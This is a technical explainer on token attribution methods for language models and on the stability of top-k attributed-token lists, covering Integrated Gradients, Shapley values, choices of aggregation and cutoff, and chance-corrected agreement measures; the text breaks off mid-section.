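# Top-k attributed tokens as a summary of a model's explanation, and how stable the list is

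## How a prediction is attributed to tokens

Token attribution explains a single output of a language model by scoring how much each piece of the input text contributed to it. If a classifier labels a film review negative, for example, an attribution method might give "dreadful" a large score and "the" a score near zero. Few readers want every score, so researchers commonly report only the few words with the largest scores and offer them as the reason for the label. This list is of little use if it changes when somebody reruns the analysis with a slightly different setting, and whether it changes depends on how the scores are computed.

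### Tokens, embeddings and targets

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of rarer words. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training (thousands of them in a current large model), and computes its output from these numbers. A token can't be changed by a fraction, but anyone with the model's weights can multiply the embedding of "dog" by one half and measure how the output changes. Gradient-based attribution depends on being able to vary embeddings in this way.

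The model outputs raw scores called logits. A classifier produces one logit for each class, and a model that continues text produces one for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, with a higher logit giving a higher probability.

An attribution method explains one number at a time, called the target, which the analyst has to choose. The target can be the logit of the model's answer, as in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), or the log-probability of a whole answer option, as in *ABLE* (2026). It can also be the difference between two logits, if the analyst wants to explain why the model preferred one output to another.

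The choice of target can change the explanation even when the model and text stay the same. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2, a small model by present standards, the text "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". When the target is the score for "barking" alone, the highest attribution usually goes to the token just before the prediction, here "from". This is reasonable because "from" calls for a verb in "-ing", but it is not very informative. When they asked why the model predicted "barking" and not "crying", the explanation highlighted "dog", and when they asked why "barking" and not "walking", it highlighted "stop". Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, also used a contrastive target. They had two Phi-3 models label prompts as "Evaluation"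 or "Deployment" and took the difference between those two logits as the target.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of contributions, one for each input feature, relative to a baseline, which is a reference input meant to carry no information. They reason that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. A positive score for "dog" is therefore a claim that the presence of "dog" raised the target, and a negative score is a claim that it lowered it. The claim applies to one output on one text, and it may be false of the model. The definition leaves open what "without" means for a word in a sentence, and methods differ on this.

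### Gradients and removals

The methods that need the least computation use the gradient at the input. For each coordinate of a token's embedding, the gradient gives the rate at which the target changes as that coordinate changes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, took the idea from computer vision and tried it on small recurrent networks, the usual architecture for text before the transformer. For "I hate the movie", all three of their networks had their largest gradients at "hate". There are two common ways to turn the gradient into a single score per token. Write $e_t$ for the embedding of token $t$ and $g_t$ for the gradient there. The gradient norm, $\lVert g_t \rVert_1$, adds up the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates, so it loses the sign. Gradient times input, $g_t \cdot e_t$, multiplies each coordinate of the gradient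 by the matching coordinate of the embedding and adds the products, which keeps the sign. Both need one forward and one backward pass through the model, however many tokens the text has.

Gradient times input, $g_t \cdot e_t$, estimates the change in the target from setting a token's embedding to zero. The estimate would be exact if the target were a linear function of the embedding, but language models are not linear. On "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network in the 2015 work had large gradients only in the second clause. Yet it classified the sentence as very negative and the second clause alone as positive, so the first clause must have made the classification negative. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives are perhaps only a rough approximation to each word's contribution. The warning still applies to transformers. In *Matryoshka attribution*,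 Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tested attribution to internal components in models of up to 8 billion parameters and described gradients as a potentially unreliable approximation of actual interventions.

Removal methods alter the text and run the model on the result. Leave-one-out erases one token at a time and takes the drop in the target as that token's score. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied it to sentiment networks and found the negative scores useful for finding errors. For example, erasing "revelatory" improved the network's prediction on a negative review that read "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Leave-one-out needs one extra model run per token but no gradients, so it also works on a model whose weights are private, provided the probabilities are visible. It works poorly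 when tokens are redundant. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and either would be enough for the label, erasing one changes nothing and both score zero.

Two other methods get around this by removing tokens in groups. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, deletes random subsets of the words and records the model's output each time. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to texts that stayed close to the original, and each word's coefficient in the formula is its score. Shapley values come from game theory. Imagine adding the tokens to an empty text one by one, noting how much the target changes when token $i$ arrives, and averaging that change over every possible order of arrival:

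$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens, $S$ runs over every subset that lacks token $i$, $F(S)$ is the target when only the tokens in $S$ are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens of $S$ come before $i$. "Dreadful" and "awful" now get half the credit each. The exact calculation needs $F$ for every subset of the tokens, and a text of 20 tokens has just over a million subsets. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which made these values popular under the name SHAP, therefore estimates them from samples. All removal methods also need a rule for how to remove a token, such as masking it or replacing it with another, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the results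 depend on that rule.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients (IG) to fix a problem with scoring tokens by the gradient at the input. A network's output often saturates, meaning that once there is enough evidence for a label, more evidence hardly changes the score. The gradient is then close to zero, and so are the gradient-based scores of the tokens that supplied the evidence.

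Their example has a single input and a single ReLU, the function that returns its argument if positive and 0 otherwise:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The function $\min(x, 1)$ equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 beyond that. Its output is 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 2. Since $x$ is the only input, it must account for the whole difference. But the slope at 2 is zero, so gradient times input gives $x$ an attribution of 2 × 0 = 0.

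IG collects the slope along the whole way from the baseline to the input, and not just at the end of it:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

$F$ is the target as a function of the input. For text, the input $x$ is all the embeddings concatenated, $x'$ is the baseline in the same format, and $i$ indexes their coordinates. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope of $F$ in coordinate $i$ along this line, and the factor in front is the change in coordinate $i$ from baseline to input. A token's score is the sum of the attributions of its coordinates.

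In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives an IG score of 1. Potts (2022) runs both methods on this function in a notebook for a Stanford course and gets the same scores, 0 and 1.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points, and $m$ is the number of steps:

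$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

Singh and Chaudhary used 50 steps and a baseline of all-zero embeddings, which is a fairly ordinary setup. Too few steps give a wrong score. With five steps in the example, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at two of them, so the score is 0.8.

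The exact integral has a property that neither the plain gradient nor leave-one-out has in general. It is called completeness, and it says that the scores sum to the target at the input minus the target at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to the line from $x'$ to $x$. It lets an analyst treat each token's attribution as a share of a known total. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses it to divide the effect of a prompt among its tokens.

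Completeness fixes the total, but not how it is divided among the inputs. Suppose the target is the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline sets both to 0, and the actual input is $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. The target goes from 0 to 1. IG gives all of this change to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two all along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input 1/2, because whichever input is changed second raises the minimum from 0 to 1, and each is second in half of the orderings. Both answers satisfy completeness, whereas leave-one-out gives each input 1, which adds up to twice the change. Sundararajan and colleagues, who compare IG and Shapley values on this function, call a preference for either one "somewhat subjective". That seems right, and it means two methods can rank the same tokens differently without a bug in either.

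### The top-k list

Take the sentence "The plot was thin but I loved it" and a sentiment classifier, with the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative" as the target. Suppose each word is one token and IG returns these scores, which are made up:

| Token | The | plot | was | thin | but | I | loved | it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.90 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 2.10 | 0.30 |

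The scores sum to 2.20, so the target must be 2.20 higher for this sentence than for the baseline. The top-k list is the k tokens with the largest scores, by absolute value unless stated otherwise. For k = 3, it is "loved", "thin" and "but".

People shorten the list of token scores mainly to help the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that nobody can understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if every weight is shown, and they limited LIME's explanations for text to K words. In one of their examples, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The short list of words behind one of its predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", so a reader can quickly see that the classifier had learned something other than religion.

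Short lists are also easy to count and to compare. Singh and Chaudhary pooled IG scores over 300 prompts, dropped every token that appeared fewer than three times, and read off the tokens that pushed the models most strongly towards "Evaluation" or towards "Deployment". In their work on erasure, Li and colleagues printed top-10 lists for three networks side by side: "masterpiece" came first for two of them and tenth for the third. Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDIntel*, ranked tokens with IG, SHAP and a method of their own on fine-tuned models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, and counted how many tokens each ranking shared with a list that GPT-4.1 had written. (A high count there means agreement with GPT-4.1's opinion about which words matter, which need not be what the fine-tuned models used.)

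Comparisons like these treat the list as a fact about a model and a text. It is also a fact about the explainer, meaning the attribution method together with all its settings. Hold the model, the text and the target fixed, and the scores can still vary with the baseline, with the number of steps, and with the explainer seed, the random seed that decides which samples an explainer draws. Not every explainer has all three:

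| Explainer | Baseline, or a stand-in for removed tokens | Steps | Explainer seed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient norm, gradient times input | no | no | no |
| Leave-one-out | yes | no | no |
| LIME, sampled Shapley values | yes | no | yes |
| IG | yes | yes | no |

In the earlier one-input function, the input's IG score is 1 with a baseline of 0. Moving the baseline to 0.5 halves the score, and keeping it at 0 but using only five steps lowers the score to 0.8. In a prompt of several hundred tokens, many with nearly equal scores, changes of this size can easily alter which tokens make the list.

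Plain IG with a fixed baseline involves no random sampling, so a second run with the same settings should return the same list. Expected Gradients, a related method that Arora and colleagues use for comparison, evaluates the gradient at random points on the line instead of evenly spaced ones, so its results depend on the seed. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies LIME's sampling step as a source of uncertainty in the explanation, and a user who runs LIME only once cannot see that uncertainty.

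## From scores to a ranked list: combining, signing and cutting

A gradient-based method returns one number for each coordinate of each embedding, or about 41,000 numbers for a 20-token sentence with 2,048-coordinate embeddings. Turning these into a ranked list requires combining them into token scores, deciding whether to keep the signs, joining word pieces into words and choosing where to cut off the list. Each decision can change the list even when the model, text and gradients stay the same, and authors often leave the details to an appendix.

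### Combining the coordinates

Gradient times input and the IG token scores above both use the signed sum of a token's coordinate contributions. The L1 norm drops the signs before adding, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, list earlier work on plain gradients that used the L1 norm, the L2 norm or the mean. (The mean is the signed sum divided by the number of coordinates, so it gives the same order as the sum.)

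Suppose there are two tokens with two coordinates each:

| Token | Contributions | Signed sum | L1 norm | L2 norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3, −3 | 0 | 6 | 4.24 |
| B | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |

The signed sum ranks B first, while both norms rank A first. Only the signed sum keeps completeness. If these are IG contributions, the target is 3 − 3 + 1 + 1 = 2 higher than at the baseline, and the signed scores add up to 2. The L1 scores add up to 8 and the L2 scores to 5.66, so they aren't shares of that difference.

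A norm keeps token A from looking irrelevant when its coordinates make large contributions of opposite sign, but the norm depends on the choice of axes. Suppose A's embedding differs from the baseline by (1, 1) and the average gradient is (3, −3), so the contributions are 3 and −3. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts the difference wholly along one axis and the gradient wholly along the other, so both contributions and their norm become 0. Yet rotating a model's embeddings and undoing the rotation before the first layer would change neither the model's outputs nor the signed sum.

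The choice between the mean and the L2 norm has a large measured effect, at least on small models. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, fine-tuned two multilingual models of about BERT's size on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They computed scores for English sentence pairs and their Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French translations, matched the words across languages, and measured the rank correlation between the English scores and the translations' scores. Switching from the mean to the L2 norm raised the correlation from 0.06 to 0.72 for gradient times input and from 0.19 to 0.61 for IG.

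Zaman and Belinkov also scored each word by the L2 norm of its embedding alone, with no gradient and no target, and that reached 0.70, which weakens this argument for the L2 norm. Much of the stability may come from embedding lengths that are similar across languages rather than from what the model did with the sentence. But embedding lengths probably don't explain all of the L2 norm's advantage. In a separate test on English, the L2 norm raised the agreement between gradient times input and the words people had highlighted from 0.40 to 0.65 (in mean average precision), while the embedding norm alone got 0.44.

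In recent work on language models, *ABLE* uses the signed sum. Leave-one-out, LIME and sampled Shapley values don't need to combine scores within a token, because they remove whole tokens and so produce a single number for each.

The choice of target also affects which tokens make the list. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) compares three targets for the same sampled token, namely its logit, log-probability and probability. A higher probability always means a higher log-probability, but the gradients of the two differ. The top-5 lists of prompt tokens shared only 43% to 60% of their members, depending on which two targets were compared.

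### Signed or absolute values

In the earlier example, "The plot was thin but I loved it", the three largest scores by absolute value belong to "loved" (2.10), "thin" (−0.90) and "but" (0.55). Ranking by signed value gives "loved", "but" and "it", so the reader doesn't learn that "thin" lowered the target by more than "but" raised it. The absolute ranking includes "thin", but if the list doesn't show signs, a reader may think "thin" is a reason why the classifier called the review positive. Ranking by absolute value and printing the sign next to each token avoids both problems and adds one character per token.

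A signed ranking also depends on which class the analyst subtracts from the other in the target. If the target is "negative" minus "positive", every score changes sign. The absolute list stays the same, but the signed list becomes "thin", "was" and "The". "The" now has a score of −0.02, so it is on the list only because k is 3. Bastings and colleagues reversed the ranking for some methods so that positive scores always meant support for the model's prediction.

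They also show that methods can rank the same token very differently. For one sentence given to a BERT sentiment classifier, the L2 norm of the gradient gave "eastwood" the highest score of all tokens, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and IG put it in the middle. The lowest signed score may be a large negative number, and ranking by absolute value would then move the token back towards the top. The L2 norm has no sign, so a list based on it can't show whether "eastwood" counted for the label or against it.

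The same choice comes up when analysts pool scores over many texts. *TopEx* (2023) pools the absolute values of each word's Shapley values. A word that raises the target in half the texts and lowers it equally in the other half gets a high pooled score. Its signed average would be zero, so it would drop off a list like Singh and Chaudhary's of tokens pushing towards "Evaluation" or "Deployment".

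### Word pieces, punctuation and template tokens

If a tokenizer splits "unloading" into "un" and "loading" and both pieces score high, one word takes up two places on the list. If the score is split between them, perhaps neither piece makes the list. *DePass* (2025), which introduces an attribution method for language models, notes that scores can disperse over the pieces of a word, such as "Catal" and "onia" for "Catalonia". It also argues that a high score on one piece can indicate what triggers the model's memory of the full word, and merging the pieces would lose this information.

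Most readers want words, so analysts merge the scores of word pieces, but they use different rules. Suppose a two-piece word has scores of 0.5 and 0.4, and a one-piece word has 0.7. Summing gives the two-piece word 0.9 and ranks it first, while taking the maximum (0.5) or the mean (0.45) ranks it second. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, use the sum because it preserves completeness. *Learning to Explain* (2026) uses the maximum for BERT's word pieces. For whole sentences, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses the mean, so that a sentence doesn't score higher merely because it is long.

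Some evidence suggests that the rule for combining scores matters little for broad conclusions. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) combines token scores into one score for each worked example in a prompt, and finds the same overall trend whether it uses the sum or the maximum. However, a trend over many prompts can stay the same even if many individual lists change.

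Analysts also leave some tokens out. BERT-style models receive special markers at the start of the input and after each sentence. Chat models receive role markers and often a fixed block of instructions with every prompt. These tokens can score high, though few readers would count them as part of the text. For IG, Zaman and Belinkov used a baseline that replaces the words with padding but keeps the markers. A marker that is the same in the baseline and the input scores exactly zero, because IG multiplies by the difference between the two.

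Punctuation in a top-k list is harder to dismiss. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) compared six attribution methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned for natural language inference. Punctuation made up roughly 10% of the top-4 tokens for gradient times input and two versions of IG, but not for the other three methods. Nearly every input consisted of two sentences that each ended in a full stop, so the full stops could hardly have helped the model choose a label. Kamp and colleagues suggest that these methods may pick up the approximate location of a signal rather than the precise token.

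Dropping punctuation makes such a list easier to read, but it also removes a sign that something is wrong with the scores. Sometimes the odd tokens are themselves the finding. Ribeiro and colleagues found that a classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which a filter for message headers would have deleted. If an analyst filters tokens, the removed tokens' share of attribution belongs next to the list.

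### Choosing k

Most analysts fix k in advance, usually between 1 and 10. This makes sense when they know how many tokens matter. Bastings and colleagues planted artificial clues in training data and set k to the number of tokens in the clue, which was 1 or 2. Without such knowledge, using the same k for every text may separate two tokens with nearly equal scores or fill the last places with tokens that hardly matter.

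Another option is to set k to a share of text length. Kamp and colleagues cite one work that used 10% of each input's length and another that used a quarter of the average length. This assumes that longer texts have a larger number of important tokens, which may be false, since one sentence can determine the verdict of a 300-word review. A fixed threshold, such as listing every token that scores above 0.1, can list too few tokens for long texts, because scores tend to shrink as texts get longer.

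A third approach lists as many tokens as it takes to reach a given share of the total attribution. The total should be the sum of the absolute values, because negative scores reduce a signed total. In the film example, "loved" and "but" have a combined score of 2.65, which is 120% of the signed total of 2.20. The absolute values add up to 4.10, and "loved", "thin" and "but" account for 87% of that.

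Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, let the scores decide. Their dynamic k comes from methods for detecting events in time series, and it works as follows:

1. Put the scores in the order of the text.
2. Mark each token whose score is higher than those of both its immediate neighbours.
3. Keep the marked tokens whose score is above the mean score of the text. Their number is k.

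In the film example, the peaks are "plot" (0.10), "but" (0.55) and "loved" (2.10). The mean is 2.20 / 8 = 0.275, so the rule drops "plot" and k is 2. The word "it" scores 0.30, which is above the mean, but isn't a peak because "loved" is next to it and scores higher. The rule is designed to treat neighbouring high scores as one signal and keep only the highest. It also excludes "thin", because a large negative score is a trough.

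The rules give different lists for the same eight scores:

| Rule | Tokens listed |
| --- | --- |
| k = 3, absolute values | loved, thin, but |
| k = 3, signed values | loved, but, it |
| A quarter of the input, absolute values | loved, thin |
| 90% of the total absolute attribution | loved, thin, but, it |
| Dynamic k | loved, but |

Kamp and colleagues tested dynamic k on a DistilBERT model and a dataset in which people had highlighted the words they found important, four on average. The mean k ranged from 4.5 for a version of SHAP to 7.3 for a version of IG that omits the multiplication by the input. They then measured how well pairs of methods agreed. A token counts as 1 if both methods list it and 0.5 if only one does. The agreement is the average over all tokens on either list, so two lists with nothing in common score 0.5.

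For gradient times input, dynamic k improved agreement by 0.10 over a fixed k of 1 but by only 0.02 over a fixed k of 4, and every fixed k above 5 did at least as well as dynamic k. Part of the gain comes from list length, because longer lists overlap more by chance and dynamic k selects nearly seven tokens on average for gradient times input.

The 2024 work tests for this by shuffling each method's scores among the tokens and applying dynamic k to the result. A method should agree more with other methods than with its own shuffled copy. Gradient times input agreed with its shuffled copy at 0.59 and with the other methods at 0.56 to 0.60. IG without the multiplication agreed with its shuffled copy at 0.60 and with the other methods at 0.58 to 0.59. For these two methods, dynamic k did not produce more agreement than chance would.

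Kamp and colleagues propose taking the mean of the positive scores only. In the film example, this raises the threshold from 0.275 to 0.525, and the score for "but" is only just above it. In their data, the change lowered the average k to between 3.3 and 4.6, close to the number of words that people highlighted. They report that all six methods now pass the shuffling test, but that is generous, because for four of the six, the lowest agreement with another method equals the agreement with the shuffled copy to two decimals.

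They also tried comparing phrases instead of tokens. A parser divides the sentence into short spans, such as "the ships" or "are unloading", and a span counts as listed if at least one of its tokens is. This helps when two methods choose different words from the same phrase, which happens often. The plain gradient picked the noun in 1,951 determiner-noun phrases, and gradient times input picked the determiner in 899 of these.

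With the original dynamic k, average agreement was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for spans. The scale starts at 0.5, so two methods shared about 22% of the tokens and 38% of the spans that either had listed. Both averages are about 0.03 above those for the shuffled copies, which scored about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for spans. Spans have a larger advantage over random lists of about four tokens, which scored 0.54 and 0.57, but that comparison is less fair because dynamic k often selects more than four tokens. Spans make the lists look more alike, but on this evidence they don't show much hidden agreement between the methods. All these results come from one small classifier and one task.

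### What the cut discards

A printed top-5 list looks the same whether its tokens hold nearly all the attribution or very little. Suppose one prompt has 15 tokens, and the top five hold 90% of the total absolute attribution. Another has 400 tokens, and the top five hold 4% each, or 20% together, while the other 395 average about 0.2%. The list is a fair summary of the scores for the first prompt, but a reader who takes it as the reason for the second prompt's output ignores 80% of the attribution.

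Proietti and colleagues show how much the choice of cutoff can matter. They asked whether the words that influence a language model's next-word prediction are the same ones that matter when its internal representations are used to predict a reader's brain activity. The main experiments used five models of 1 to 2 billion parameters and brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. For each task, they ranked the context words with IG and took the smallest set that reached a given share of the total attribution, from 1% to 98%.

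When each set contained up to 10% of the text's words, the number of words in both sets was about 0.1 to 0.2 of the number in either. At 98%, it was above 0.8. An analyst who looked at only one of these results would conclude that the two tasks use different words or the same words, depending on the cutoff. Proietti and colleagues rightly report the whole curve and a random baseline, since two sets that each contain most of the text must overlap.

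They also counted how many words each task needed to reach a given share of the attribution. Next-word prediction needed more words in early layers, and brain prediction needed more in middle and late layers. With a fixed k, the two lists would have covered different shares, and which list covered more would have depended on the layer.

The cut also discards the gap between the k-th score and the (k+1)-th. This gap at the cut determines how easily the list can change. If every score changes by less than half the gap, the same k tokens stay on the list, because the k-th score can't fall far enough to meet the one below it as that one rises. In the film example, ranked by absolute value, the gap at k = 3 is 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25, so the same three tokens stay on the list if all changes are smaller than 0.125. At k = 5, the gap is 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02, and changes of little more than 0.01 can replace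 "plot" with "I".

*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) bases a measure of robustness on the same idea. Its "top-k thickness" is the expected gap between the scores of features on the list and those off it when the input varies within a small neighbourhood. The measure excludes changes of order within the list, on the grounds that people mainly look at which features are on it. In a top-three list, for example, a token that falls from first place to third is still shown, and drops out only if it falls to fourth or lower.

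Even the full set of scores does not show how tokens work together. When either "dreadful" or "awful" is enough for the label "negative", Shapley values split the credit equally between them. They also split it equally between "not" and "good" when that label requires both. The two lists look the same, although deleting "not" would reverse the label and deleting "dreadful" would leave it unchanged.

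Bastings and colleagues planted some clues that work only in combination. In one version, the label depended on which of two special tokens came first, and neither token predicted anything by itself. A top-2 list can correctly name both tokens without showing that their order matters. Something similar happens in real reviews, where BERT classifiers have learned to rely on phrases such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest. The list might contain "3" and "10", but "3" alone doesn't indicate a bad review, and "10" also appears in "10 out of 10", which indicates a very good one.

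## Measuring whether two lists agree

Suppose a second explainer scores "The plot was thin but I loved it" for the same classifier and the same target. The scores are again made up:

| Token | The | plot | was | thin | but | I | loved | it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First explainer | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.90 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 2.10 | 0.30 |
| Second explainer | 0.02 | 0.09 | −0.05 | −1.60 | −0.40 | 0.12 | 1.50 | 0.25 |

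The first explainer's top five tokens by absolute value are "loved", "thin", "but", "it" and "plot". The second's are "thin", "loved", "but", "it" and "I". The lists share four tokens, but their top tokens differ, and "but" raised the target in one list and lowered it in the other. Common measures of agreement score this pair from 0.20 to 0.95, depending on which of these differences they count.

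### Shared tokens, order and sign

Overlap at k is the number of shared tokens divided by k, here 4/5 = 0.80. Jaccard at k divides the number of shared tokens by the number found on either list, here 4/6 = 0.67. If two lists of k tokens share m of them, adding the lengths of the lists gives 2k but counts the shared tokens twice. The number of different tokens is therefore 2k − m, and

$$J = \frac{m}{2k - m}$$

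For lists of equal length, the overlap $o = m/k$ and Jaccard $J$ can be calculated from each other, using $J = o/(2 - o)$ and $o = 2J/(1 + J)$. The main danger is comparing one author's overlap with another's Jaccard, since an overlap of 0.50 is a Jaccard of 0.33. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024) calls Jaccard "fairly coarse", since a value of 0.50 means that a third of the words on the list are new. With k = 3, the only possible Jaccard values are 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.

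Neither measure detects a change of order or sign, and users care about both. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explainers in their work at American technology and finance companies. For 21 of them, the set of top features (inputs such as tokens) was the most critical information, and they typically looked at the top 5 to 10. But 19 also counted a difference in sign as disagreement, and 18 a difference in order. All but one thought the scores weren't comparable across methods, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities.

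Krishna and colleagues therefore devised six measures that ignore the size of the scores, except to rank them. The table includes all six, along with Jaccard, the top-1 flip rate and Kendall's correlation:

| Measure | Calculation | This pair | Change it can't detect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap at k ("feature agreement") | shared tokens / k | 0.80 | order, sign |
| Jaccard at k | shared tokens / tokens on either list | 0.67 | order, sign |
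| Sign agreement | shared tokens with the same sign / k | 0.60 | order |
| Rank agreement | tokens in the same place on both lists / k | 0.40 | sign, how far a token moved |
| Signed rank agreement | tokens with the same place and sign / k | 0.20 | how far a token moved |
| Top-1 flip rate | share of texts whose first token differs | a flip | anything below first place, sign |
| Spearman, all tokens | correlation between the two sets of ranks | 0.95 | whether a change affects the list |
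| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of tokens in the same order / all pairs | 0.93 | whether a change affects the list |
| Kendall, all tokens | (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs | 0.86 | whether a change affects the list |

The last three rows rank tokens by absolute value, so they also ignore signs.

Two lists can share most of their features but differ greatly in which ones they rank highest. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model, which uses tabular data about borrowers rather than text. The two top-10 lists share eight features, but the top-3 lists share only one, and LIME's top feature ranks eleventh in SHAP.

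Rank agreement, by contrast, is too sensitive to small shifts in order. If the second explainer had put "I" first and moved "loved", "thin", "but" and "it" down one place each, the overlap would still be 0.80 but the rank agreement would be 0. Sign agreement is hard to interpret without the overlap, because a score of 0.60 can mean three shared tokens with matching signs or five shared tokens with two conflicts.

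### How much agreement chance produces

Two lists from a short text have to share some tokens. If each contains five of the same eight tokens, they have at least two in common. If one list is fixed and the other is drawn at random from the n tokens of the text, each token on the fixed list has a probability of k/n of being on the random one. The fixed list has k tokens, so the expected number of shared tokens is k × k/n = k²/n, and the expected overlap is k/n.

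For the film sentence, this chance level is 5/8 = 0.63, so an overlap of 0.80 is weak evidence of agreement. In a text of 20 tokens, the chance level is 0.25 and the same overlap means more. A corrected score sets chance to 0 and perfect agreement to 1:

$$\frac{\text{overlap} - k/n}{1 - k/n}$$

This gives 0.47 for the 8-token text and 0.73 for the 20-token text. The corrected score equals Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two annotators, when each marks k of the n tokens. For Jaccard, applying the conversion formula to k/n closely approximates the chance level (0.45 for the film sentence, where the exact value is 0.47).

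The corrected score doesn't show how easily luck could produce a result. The probability that two random lists share exactly m tokens is

$$P(m) = \frac{\binom{k}{m}\binom{n-k}{k-m}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Two random top-5 lists share four or more tokens 29% of the time when both are drawn from the same 8 tokens, but only 0.5% when drawn from the same 20. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) tests whether overlap exceeds chance for lists of attention heads, which are components of a language model. With hundreds of texts, even a tiny excess over chance will pass such a test, so the corrected score is still needed to measure the size of the agreement.

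Some papers instead report agreement as a multiple of the chance level. In Proietti and colleagues' comparison of next-word and brain prediction, the Jaccard index of the two word sets was 1.5 to 2 times the chance level until the sets held 80% of the attribution. The maximum possible multiple depends on the text. When each list holds five of a text's eight tokens, even identical lists have only 1.6 times the overlap expected by chance.

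Ignoring chance makes longer lists look more alike than they are. *PLEX* (2025) compares a new explainer with LIME on emotion classification. The top word was the same nearly 80% of the time. Overlap was 55% for two words and about 50% for three, then rose steadily with k. The overlap expected by chance also rises with k, from 15% at k = 3 to 50% at k = 10 in a 20-word sentence, and overlap always reaches 100% when k equals the length of the sentence. The rise therefore need not reflect the growing consensus that *PLEX* infers from it. The initial fall is more informative. An overlap of 55% at k = 2 means 1.1 shared words on average, so the two lists often matched on the first word but usually not on the second.

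Shorter texts also raise the overlap expected by chance. *Explainable News Summarization* (Aswani and Shetty, 2024) compared four explainers on BART and PEGASUS, two summarization models much smaller than current language models, and ranked sentences instead of tokens. When Aswani and Shetty split each article into segments and explained each one separately, the top-4 overlap between attention weights and Gradient SHAP (a version of IG with random sampling) rose from 0.33 to 0.67 on one dataset. They concluded that segmentation reduces disagreement. But if an article has 30 sentences and a segment has eight, the chance level for k = 4 rises from 0.13 to 0.50, which could account for most of the gain. Spearman correlation, whose chance level is zero at any length, did not improve overall.

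Pairwise rank agreement has a chance level of 0.5. Aswani and Shetty report 0.54 between attention weights and LIME on whole articles in the other dataset. This is only slightly above chance, equivalent to a Kendall correlation of 0.08 if there are no ties.

Even agreement above k/n is weak evidence that the lists reflect the model, because two explainers that both prefer nouns and verbs to words like "the" will exceed it anyway. If eight of the 20 tokens in a text are content words and both explainers list only those, the relevant chance level for k = 5 rises from 0.25 to 0.63.

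### Correlation over all tokens

Spearman's correlation uses the difference $d_t$ between token t's ranks under the two explainers:

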